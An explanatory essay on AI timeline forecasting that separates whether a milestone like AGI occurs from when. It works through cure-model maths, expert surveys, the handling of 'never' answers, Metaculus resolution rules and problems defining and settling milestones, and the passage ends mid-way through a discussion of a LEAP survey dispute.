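# Separating whether from when in forecasts of AI milestones

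## What a timeline forecast says about occurrence and about timing

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined milestone. The milestone can be narrow, such as a benchmark score or the solution of an open problem in mathematics, or very broad. The best-known broad milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Other forecasts concern transformative AI, whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Governments, companies and researchers consult these forecasts when deciding what to prepare for and how quickly.

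News coverage usually reduces a timeline to a few words, such as "AGI by 2040". For example, the show notes for an episode of the Limitless Podcast attribute "a 60% chance of AGI by 2040" to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. That forecast combines a claim about occurrence, or whether AGI will ever arrive, with a claim about timing, or when it will arrive if it does. A reader can't tell from it how the remaining 40% is divided. All of it could be on AGI arriving later in the 2040s, or all of it on AGI never being built.

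### A date that may not exist

Forecasters can separate whether a milestone will be reached from when by treating its date as an unknown quantity T, which is infinite if nobody ever reaches the milestone. Medical statisticians face the same situation, because some patients relapse after treatment and others never do. They have used cure models for it since the 1940s, as Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*. *Laplacian-P-splines for Bayesian inference in the mixture cure model* (2021) gives the event T = +∞ a positive probability, and contrasts this with standard survival models, which assume that everyone eventually has the event. A forecaster who draws a curve over future dates and makes it add up to 100% has likewise assumed, perhaps without meaning to, that AGI will eventually arrive.

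Now fix a horizon H, the last date that the forecast covers, and define three quantities:

- p = P(T ≤ H), the probability that the milestone occurs by the horizon.
- G(t) = P(T ≤ t | T ≤ H), the conditional timing distribution. It gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t, assuming that it arrives by the horizon.
- F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the cumulative probability that the milestone has arrived by date t, with no such assumption.

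For every date t up to the horizon,

F(t) = p × G(t).

The identity holds because a milestone that arrives by t has also arrived by H. The probability that it arrives by t is therefore the probability that it arrives by H, multiplied by the probability that it arrives by t given that it arrives by H. At the horizon, G reaches 100% and F reaches p. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues write the same equation for patients, with p as the share who are not cured. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of this literature, places p in the "incidence" part of the model and G in the "latency" part.

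p and G are defined only once the forecaster names a horizon. A forecaster might give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, 60% by 2060 and 80% by 2100. If the horizon is 2100, p is 80% and G(2040) is 50%. If it is 2060, p is 60% and G(2040) is 67%. The product is 40% in both cases because the forecaster's beliefs are the same.

The hazard is the probability that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Epoch AI, a research group, writes the hazard for AGI as P(AGI next year | no AGI yet).

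### Two forecasters who agree about 2040

Suppose that at the end of 2026 two forecasters, Ada and Ben, both give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. Ada is certain that it will arrive this century, but probably after 2040. Ben thinks that current methods will either produce it by 2040 or never produce it. Ada's probability p that AGI arrives by 2100 is therefore 100%, while Ben's is 40%.

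| By the end of | Ada: G(t) | Ada: F(t) = 1.0 × G(t) | Ben: G(t) | Ben: F(t) = 0.4 × G(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 5% | 60% | 24% |
| 2035 | 20% | 20% | 90% | 36% |
| 2040 | 40% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 2060 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| 2100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

A dated binary question (a yes-or-no question with a deadline) does not distinguish between these two if its deadline is 2040. Both answer 40%, so they get the same score whatever happens.

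Ben and Ada would advise a government very differently. Ben would spend on preparations that are ready by 2030, since more than half of his probability of AGI falls before then, and he would wind them down after 2040. Ada would put much more into work that takes twenty years to produce results, such as training specialists or building institutions, because 60% of her probability lies beyond 2040. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2040, Ada would give it a two-in-three chance of arriving by 2060 (the 40 points she puts on 2041 to 2060, divided by the 60 points remaining), while Ben would give it no chance.

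Ben is a simplified figure, but some real forecasters, including Patel, hold similar views. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described AGI timelines as "this decade or bust", then qualified this by explaining that "bust" meant a lower probability per year. His reason is that the computing power used to train leading systems has grown more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, electricity and money rule out that pace after about 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms. On this view, F rises steeply for a few years and then more slowly. Nobody could recover that shape from "60% by 2040", because someone who expects steady progress through the 2030s might give the same forecast.

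### Forecasts with no median year

Most people who ask about timelines want a single year, usually the median, which is the date at which F reaches 50%. F never rises above p, so a forecaster whose p is below 50% has no median date within the horizon, or no median date at all if p covers all future time. Asking for a median year therefore assumes that the milestone is at least as likely as not to occur.

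Ben has no median year because he thinks it more likely than not that AGI never arrives. If pressed for one, he may well give the median of G, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived *if it arrives*, which for him falls before the end of 2030. Ada's median is around 2045. Anyone comparing the two answers would wrongly conclude that Ben is more confident than Ada that AGI will arrive.

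The gap between the two medians shrinks as p approaches 100%, because F reaches 50% where G reaches 0.5/p. If p is 99%, that is the 50.5th percentile of G, and the difference hardly matters. If p is 80%, it is the 62.5th percentile, which can be many years after G's median when the distribution has a long tail.

Any probability of "never", however small, makes the mean date infinite or undefined. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short LessWrong note, makes this point against the casual use of phrases like "a two-year timeline". It advises stating which measure one is using, and mentioning the chance of "never" if it is more than negligible. The mode, or single most likely year, can also cause confusion because it may differ from the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, their scenario of very fast AI progress, to explain that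 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

A questionnaire can avoid forcing respondents to name a year by letting them answer "never". Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), a survey of AI researchers, asked for the years at which the probability of human-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, with a box marked "never" beside each. Someone who thought the probability would reach 10% but never 50% could have given a year for 10% and ticked "never" for the other two.

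### "Never" and "not by the horizon"

The remaining probability, 1 − p, covers two outcomes. The milestone may arrive after the horizon, or it may never arrive, for instance because of a catastrophe or because governments enforce a permanent ban. Since "not by 2100" includes the possibility of "never", a forecaster can assign 20% to the first and 2% to the second.

Observation alone does not separate whether an event happens from when it happens. *It's About Time* (Singer and Willett, 1993) uses the careers of 3,941 special educators to study whether and when teachers leave. *A Framework for Investigating Event Occurrence*, a set of notes on Singer and Willett's textbook, reports that the records for 44% of these teachers end without a departure date. Statisticians call such cases censored. The data don't distinguish teachers who might have left the following year from those who might have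 stayed for decades.

Following many cases for long enough can help separate whether an event will happen from when. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues plot the share of leukaemia patients in one arm of a trial who had not yet relapsed, died or failed initial treatment. Over about seven years of follow-up, the curve drops and then stays flat for more than a year, which suggests that a group of patients will stay well for a long time. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve is still falling, so nobody could estimate the cured share from it.

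Forecasters of AGI have only one history to observe, not hundreds of patients, so they can't watch for a curve to flatten as the doctors can. Each further year without AGI is consistent with both "never" and "later", so a probability of "never" remains a judgement that no date will settle. Forecasters therefore have good reason to give a probability for a fixed horizon, such as "not by 2100", which can eventually be tested, even when they mainly want to know whether AGI will ever arrive.

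### Questions, resolutions and sources

The most careful forecasts are answers to written questions. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts from the public, publishes questions in standard forms such as "Will X happen by Y?" and "When will X occur?". Each has criteria, set in advance, for what counts. A yes-or-no question can resolve, or be officially settled, as yes or no, as ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or as annulled if an assumption behind the question fails. A date question can also resolve as later than the last date offered. Metaculus resolved "When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?" as later than 29 March 2022, the upper bound, because no booster had flown by then. That resolution meant "not by the horizon", and the rocket flew the next year.

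After a question resolves, each forecast receives a score based on the forecast and the outcome. Serious platforms use proper scoring rules. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that under these rules, forecasters can get the best score on average only by reporting what they sincerely believe.

Forecasts of AI milestones come from roughly four kinds of source:

- Researcher surveys, such as Müller and Bostrom's, put the same questions to many specialists at once. Sarma and colleagues value their sample sizes and warn that the answers shift with the wording.
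- Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus react faster to news. They need criteria that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that the resulting narrow definitions of AGI make the dates earlier.
- Expert panels return to the same people over time. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is the main example, and it asked about the occurrence of AGI and its timing separately.
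- Public statements by company leaders, investors and commentators reach the widest audience and seldom come with criteria. Outsiders have to grade them after the fact, as Todd (2026) did in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### Accountable and informative forecasts

Two standards are useful for judging all of these forecasts. A forecast is *accountable* if events can show it is wrong within a useful time, and *informative* if the answer distinguishes between differing views.

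To be held to account, a forecast needs a clear definition of the event as well as a deadline. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". The report regularly grades its own predictions, and it marked two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on the report, the AGI prediction doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear what the grader will check. The forecast "AGI will arrive eventually" has no deadline, so even with a clear definition, AGI's failure to arrive by a given date wouldn't count against it.

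A single outcome is weak evidence that a probability forecast was wrong, because a forecast of 60% is compatible with either result. Judging a forecaster takes a record of scores over many questions, and those questions must resolve while people still care about the answers. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

A question that meets one of the two standards often fails the other. A question about whether a leading model will gain one more point on some benchmark by next month may be accountable, but if Ada and Ben both say 97%, the answer cannot help anyone choose between them. Their forecasts for "AGI by 2100?" differ by 60 percentage points, but a "no" would come too late to be useful to either of them.

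A deadline of 2030 looks like a reasonable compromise, since Ada gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by then and Ben gives it 24%. If AGI does arrive by 2030, an onlooker who started out trusting them equally should move to about 83% in favour of Ben's view, because he thought this almost five times as likely as Ada did. If it does not, as both of them expect, the onlooker should move only to about 56% in favour of Ada's view, because she gave that outcome 95% and Ben gave it 76%.

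## Finding what a published forecast assumes about occurrence

Ada and Ben each stated how likely AGI is to arrive by 2100 and when it would come if it did. Published timelines seldom set out both. A reader can often recover them from the questionnaire and the methods section, or at least find out which of the two is missing. Five checks do most of the work:

1. Read the question that the forecasters answered, not a summary of it. Note which event counts, and when they answered.
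2. List the conditions. Some questions tell people to assume that science continues, or that nobody slows development on purpose.
3. See whether a forecaster could answer "never" or "after the last date", and what the publisher did with those answers.
4. If the publisher drew a curve through the answers, find out whether the curve has to reach 100%, and how much of it lies beyond the last date that anyone considered.
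5. Recompute the cumulative probability F(t) without the conditions, as far as the published numbers allow, and take the median from that.

### LEAP's two-part question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is easy to audit because it asks about occurrence and timing separately. In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AGI is to exist before 2100 and, if it does, in what year it will arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

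The institute's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median date, next to the statement that most of them expect AGI this century. Hurried readers will take this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance is 40%, which is the probability that AGI occurs at all multiplied by the 50% probability that it arrives by 2050 if it does occur.

| By | G(t): if AGI arrives before 2100 | F(t) = 0.8 × G(t) |
|---|---|---|
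| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

F reaches 50% where G reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between G's 50% mark in 2050 and its 75% mark in 2065, so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median at about 2057 or 2058. F reaches 25% in about 2042, compared with 2039 for G, and 75% around 2090, compared with 2065. The 2090 date is rough because there is no published figure between 2065 and 2100. The middle half of the probability spans nearly 50 years under F and 26 under G. The panel's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, also gave 80% for occurrence, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional probability of occurrence by 2047 is about 40%.

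These products are approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the individual products. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panelists' own probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 16% and 86%, with a median of 25%. If the same conditional chances belong to different panelists, in the order 90%, 20% and 50%, that median becomes 45%. The conditional median also gives a panelist who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving the same weight as one who is certain it will. Anyone with the individual answers can avoid both problems by multiplying each panelist's probabilities before taking the median.

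The definition needs the same care as the dates. The institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the results describes a harder milestone, beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Someone who relied on the footnote would attach the 80% to the wrong milestone. Strictly, the 80% is also a forecast that most panelists will agree that AGI exists. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute once reported an earlier forecast of panelists' votes as a plain probability and then corrected it.

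### Conditions that drop out of the headline

One of the most quoted dates in the field comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" (full wording in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

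The assumption about science removes wars, catastrophes and perhaps some bans, which are among the main reasons why the milestone might never arrive. To put them back, a reader needs a probability of disruption:

F(t) = P(no disruption) × P(arrival by t | no disruption) + P(disruption) × P(arrival by t | disruption).

If a reader thinks there is a 15% chance of a disruption that would rule out arrival by 2047, the 50% chance of arrival by then falls to 42.5%. The 15% can't come from the survey, because respondents weren't asked how likely such a disruption is.

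The instruction about feasibility changes the event that respondents are forecasting. For the survey's narrower tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. Such a milestone can occur without anyone building the system, so a government ban on using it would not prevent the milestone. An outsider would also find it hard to say when the milestone occurred.

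Writers who cite a forecast tend to leave out its conditions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) repeats the survey's 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047 but omits the assumption about science, so a reader would take the numbers as unconditional.

Recent forecasts by specialists carry conditions too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human ones without AI. They also call for an industry-wide pause, which the condition rules out. If "likely" means 70%, and a reader gives a one-in-five chance to a slowdown that pushes the milestone past 2027, the unconditional probability is 56%. In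 the next sentence they give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 but do not repeat the condition, so an auditor has to ask whether it still applies.

### What happened to the people who answered "never"

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box beside each of their three probabilities. Of their 170 respondents, 2 ticked it for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, 7 for a 50% chance and 28 (16.5%) for a 90% chance. A tick beside 90% means only that the respondent's p, over all future time, is below 90%. These respondents, too, assumed that science would continue, so the risk of a catastrophe can't explain their doubt.

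Müller and Bostrom left the "never" ticks out of their averages, so their median date for a 90% chance, 2075, covers only respondents who named a year. If all 142 respondents who didn't tick "never" named a year, and "never" counts as later than any year, the median of the whole group falls at about the 60th percentile of the named years, which would be 2075 or later. For the 50% chance, the same correction moves the median only to about the 52nd percentile, so the headline date of 2040 hardly depends on how one treats "never".

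Müller and Bostrom also reprint a poll from AI@50, a 2006 conference, where 50 of 123 participants (41%) answered "never" when asked how soon machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. That milestone is more demanding than the one in Müller and Bostrom's own survey, which required only that machines carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The AI@50 poll also allowed only one answer, so someone who gave "never" a 60% chance would naturally have picked it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the same person could still have named a year by which the milestone had a 10% chance of being reached.

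Some doubters may not tick a "never" box even when a survey offers one. Earlier in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, agreed that no research method will ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence. Yet only two of the 170 ticked "never" when asked by what year the milestone would have a 10% chance of existing. Either many people misread one of the questions, or they hesitated to rule the milestone out when they had to put a probability on it.

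### Curves that must reach 100%

AI Impacts collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. Half gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities, a difference that itself moves the dates. The group then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points and averaged the curves. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and a density over the waiting time t proportional to

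t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ).

The cumulative curve approaches 100% for any values of k and θ, so it cannot represent a respondent who thinks the milestone may never arrive.

Some respondents, for example, gave probabilities for the automation of all occupations. Their median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. If these are treated as one person's answers, a gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 years fits them well, giving 0.5%, 2% and 10%. The curve then reaches 50% after about 158 years, in 2181, and 90% after about 366 years. But the person expressed no view on what happens after 50 years, and a curve that levels off at 12% can fit the same three answers just as closely. The answers are therefore as consistent with a p of 12% as with a p of 100%, and the 100% comes from the analyst's choice of curve.

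In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) found cases where the fitted curve did not reflect doubts that respondents had expressed. A curve with two adjustable numbers can generally pass through two points but not three, and AI Impacts' fitting method sometimes ignored the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

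### "Never" written as a number

Adamczewski also published summaries of the raw answers. Respondents who gave years typed them into text fields, and some of the numbers were enormous.

| Years until this probability | All tasks: mean | All tasks: median | All occupations: mean | All occupations: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 5 | 508,000 | 40 |
| 50% | 1,310 | 20 | 784,000 | 70 |
| 90% | 457,000 | 50 | 1,010,000 | 100 |

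A mean of 784,000 years beside a median of 70 must come from a few huge answers, because 85% of respondents wrote 200 years or less. About 387 people answered this version, half of the 774 who saw the question on occupations. Two answers of 100 million years would alone produce a mean of about 517,000, three about 775,000 and four about 1.03 million. These are close to the three means in the table. Other combinations could produce similar means, and readers can check the anonymised answers, which AI Impacts has released.

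Nobody who types 100 million years is estimating a date, so these people probably meant "never". Typing errors and jokes could also explain such answers, but they should be about equally common at each probability. Answers that reflect real doubt should become more common as the probability rises, as they did with Müller and Bostrom's "never" boxes. The answers on tasks follow that pattern, with a mean of 41 years for 10% and 457,000 years for 90%. People who thought the milestone more likely than not, but never 90% likely, would give answers like these.

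The means can't show how many such people there were, because four of them could account for the whole effect. Others may have written 500 or 1,000 years, or left the field blank. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, respondents most often skipped the question asking for the number of years until machines could replace AI researchers, and 10% of those who saw it gave no answer. Some of them may have skipped it because no number matched their view.

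### How much the choice of curve matters

Adamczewski's results also provide the best defence of the published dates. He replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points, and also tried other standard families, but the aggregate barely changed. Most individual gamma fits were acceptable, and the poor ones had little effect on the average.

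This answers the objection that the gamma distribution distorts what respondents wrote. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the distribution leaves no room for "never", because the alternatives were also ordinary distributions over dates, which eventually reach 100%. Whether that matters depends on how far a date lies beyond the years respondents were asked about. The 50% date for tasks, 2047, was 24 years away, and AI Impacts had asked for probabilities up to 40 years ahead, so the answers constrain any reasonable curve at that date. The 50% date for occupations, 2116, was 93 years away. Half of the respondents had given no probability beyond 50 years, and their average at 50 years was 25%, so everything after 2073 for this group comes from the fitted curve.

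The method of combining people's answers made far more difference than the shape of the curves. AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year, which preserves the doubts of a minority. If a quarter of respondents stay near zero, the average can't rise much above 75%. When Adamczewski used this method, the curve for occupations did not reach 80% until 2843. He preferred the median respondent's probability for each year, which ignores a minority of sceptics once most people are confident. Pooling the answers on tasks and occupations in this way, he got 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, though he had very low confidence that the median is an improvement. Anyone who quotes a date for 80% or 90% from such a survey should therefore say how the analysts combined the answers.

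### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

The 69 years between the two dates are hard to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to take over every occupation. Yet Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They do not know the cause and offer several candidates:

- Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted.
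- Respondents who saw the question about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking through examples may have made them more cautious.
- They may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have forecast the adoption of the machines, despite the instruction to consider feasibility only.

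The raw averages allow a test of the first explanation. Respondents who gave probabilities put the average chance of all tasks becoming automatable within ten years at 18.3%, and of all occupations at 6.0%. Suppose the two groups disagreed only about the chance of disruption. Without disruption, occupations would then be as likely to become automatable as tasks, so the chance of disruption within ten years would have to be at least 1 − 6.0/18.3, or 67%. The same calculation for twenty years gives 65%. Very few AI researchers can have thought a collapse of science that likely, so the missing condition explains at most a small part of the gap.

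Specialists also mistake feasibility for adoption, which makes it more plausible that respondents did. Sarma and colleagues describe the estimate for occupations as requiring "economic deployment", which the question told respondents to ignore. If many respondents made the same mistake, 2116 is a date for a different milestone, which laws, customs and costs could delay long after the machines became possible.

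Works that report the survey's dates usually give only the earlier one. Among twenty works citing the survey, Adamczewski found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. A writer who quotes only 2047 leaves out that respondents from the same population, asked nearly the same question, did not reach even odds until the next century.

These figures are also three years old. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, using almost identical questions, and published the results in 2026. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, slightly later than the 2050 implied by the 2023 survey. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The 2054 median may have combined researchers who expected a solution in the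 2040s with others who doubted that machines would ever produce one, and it does not show how many held each view.

### Date questions with an open end

Metaculus's date questions on AGI run up to a last date. If that upper bound is open, forecasters can place probability beyond it. An auditor should check that share first, because it is the site's equivalent of 1 − p, with the last date as the horizon. If the upper bound is closed, forecasters have to place all of their probability before it, so the question assumes that AGI will arrive by then.

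With an open bound, the median that Metaculus displays is taken over the whole distribution, including the part beyond the last date. It is therefore a median of F, while LEAP's 2050 is a median of G. A forecaster who shared the views of LEAP's median expert would have a median of 2057 or 2058 on Metaculus and 2050 in LEAP's results.

This matters whenever someone compares dates from different sources. Sarma and colleagues compare central estimates in the 2030s, from prediction markets and models of computing power, with the AI Impacts survey's estimate of 2047. The survey's date assumes that science continues undisrupted. Without that assumption, the date would be later and the gap between the researchers and the markets would be wider.

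## Defining the milestone so that its occurrence can be settled

Nobody can compare or score two forecasts unless they concern the same event. Ada's 5% and Ben's 24% for AGI by 2030 may reflect different views of the technology, or they may reflect the same view and different definitions. Ada might reserve "AGI" for machines that outdo every professional, while Ben might apply it to a competent office assistant. A vague definition causes more trouble when it's time to score the forecasts. If half of all specialists think at the end of 2030 that AGI arrived in 2028, and the rest think it has yet to arrive, nobody can mark a forecast of occurrence right or wrong, and there is no agreed date for scoring a forecast of timing.

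Even a bet with a price and a deadline can be hard to settle. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes one that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016 on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear whether a company's test kitchen that at first gave its food away counted as a restaurant selling something, and whether "regularly" referred to the end of 2021 or to any earlier period. An arbiter had to decide, and remained unsure that the decision was correct.

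### Five choices that fix the event

The writer of a forecasting question has to choose between asking about capability and asking about adoption. LEAP, in a 2025 question about AI progress, told panelists to consider what AI systems could do and ignore how widely people used them. The State of AI Report chose adoption when it predicted that a major retailer would report over 5% of online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that advertising spending on such agents would reach $5 billion. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) marked the prediction as a miss because neither threshold was shown to have been met, although it cited one founder who reported about $1 billion a year in transactions. Lee considers it the most useful of that year's predictions because the miss shows that agents had begun to shop, but only on a small scale. Adoption usually leaves public records,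 such as sales and laws, whereas a capability can exist inside a company for months before outsiders hear of it.

It also matters whether one system must do everything. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a single commercially available system that excels in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the 2025 question, each capability counted once some system had it, so a collection of specialised products could qualify. The writer should also specify what counts as part of a "system". *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a coding study in which better tools, context and feedback raised one model's success rate on 100 tasks from 52.5% to 65.5%, which would have taken it past a 60% threshold without any change to the model itself.

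Someone or something has to judge the outcome, and the sections below compare benchmarks, individuals and panels in that role.

The writer must then pick which date counts. An AI proof of a Millennium Prize problem, for example, could be dated from its announcement, its verification or the award of the prize. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year in which most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after the system went on sale. The source named to confirm an event may also never do so. Gil recounts how the trading site Tradesports ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, and named the US Department of Defense as the source. North Korea launched the missile, but the department refused to comment, so Tradesports settled the contract as "no".

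The last choice is what to do if the measure disappears, and OpenAI provided a clear example in 2025.

### The risk category that OpenAI removed

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on an AI Digest survey that collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Some questions used the risk levels, from Low to Critical, that OpenAI assigned to its own models before adding safeguards. As *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk at the time, and its model o1-preview had scored Medium on persuasion. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would report a score of High or above by the end of 2025. The community forecast on Metaculus's copy of the question, *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*, was 15%.

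By May 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework. The company said it would handle persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Because OpenAI no longer scored persuasion, nobody could settle the question as its writers had intended. The same post abandons a related question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because OpenAI had also changed how it tracked those.

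Someone who read the persuasion question literally could still answer "no", since OpenAI would not have reported a High score by the deadline. That answer would give the same credit to a forecaster who doubted that AI could persuade people and to one who guessed that OpenAI would reorganise its categories. Annulling the question would avoid this but discard the forecasts. A fallback could have prevented the problem, such as having three named evaluators apply OpenAI's last published description of "High" to its best model.

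### Benchmark thresholds

A benchmark score is the easiest criterion to check, and it can be informative quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts. In spring 2026, the median expert surveyed by LEAP predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

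Such a number is hard to connect to a broader milestone. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally used METR's horizons to estimate when this would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it calls this a huge weakness, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. A question that settled when an AI reached a one-month horizon, for example, might settle years before or after an Automated Coder arrived.

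Benchmarks also change while forecasts are open. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public records on 62 AI systems and 12 versions of benchmarks. Seven systems had scores on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's time horizon. Costa took the logarithm of each score to base 2 and fitted a line:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon).

Costa estimated β at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If β were 1, the revision would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor, and a question writer could use that factor to convert an old threshold. At 1.206, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, and a steady trend has a doubling time about 17% shorter on the new version. Extrapolating the trend to a fixed number of hours could therefore give a different date even though no model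 has changed.

Seven systems is a small sample, and the interval almost includes 1. Costa calculates that it would take about 31 systems to detect a 10% departure reliably. The slope can also depend on the scale used. When six systems' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were compared with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 1.312 on raw percentages but 0.976 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The tests also differ in content, so no scale is obviously right. A clause such as "or the equivalent score on a successor benchmark" therefore requires a judgement, and the question should name who will make it.

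A second, independent measure would be a good fallback, but it may be hard to find. In Costa's record, 52 of 71 substantive quantitative results (73%) came from METR's programme. Costa chose which systems to audit and did not attempt a census, so the share in the wider literature may differ. Anyone using a benchmark can still borrow from Costa's checklist for dated forecasts, which includes the benchmark's version, the method for linking versions, and the exact model, tools, judge and computing budget.

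### One person's verdict

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked when "advanced AI" would exist, and asked separately about the event "Nick Bostrom Affirms Existence of AGI". Bostrom is the philosopher who ran the 2016 survey with Müller. He can judge without a benchmark and take account of developments that nobody foresaw in 2022. But he may set an unusual standard, change it, or decline to give a verdict. He was born in 1973, so he is unlikely to be alive to settle a question that runs to 2100.

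*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, over the course of the tournament, the standard deviation of specialists' median estimates rose by 35% for advanced AI and by 207% for Bostrom's verdict. Discussion may have exposed different opinions about Bostrom as well as about AI. But a few extreme answers could also have caused the increase, and the superforecasters moved closer together on both questions, so this is weak evidence against using a person as judge.

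Forecasters can also judge their own predictions. Metaculus, in *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), asked how many of that year's predictions the report's authors would judge true a year later. The community's median forecast was about 4, and the answer was 5. The question was settled without trouble, but anyone answering it had to forecast how leniently the authors would judge as well as what would happen in AI.

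### A panel's verdict and the LEAP dispute

LEAP relies on a majority of its panelists to settle a question, which protects the question against one person's death or stubbornness. But the forecast then depends on how well the panel judges. The institute overlooked this in 2025 when it reported one of its first questions.

LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match when that date came. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not mean he has a 55% chance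 of winning.

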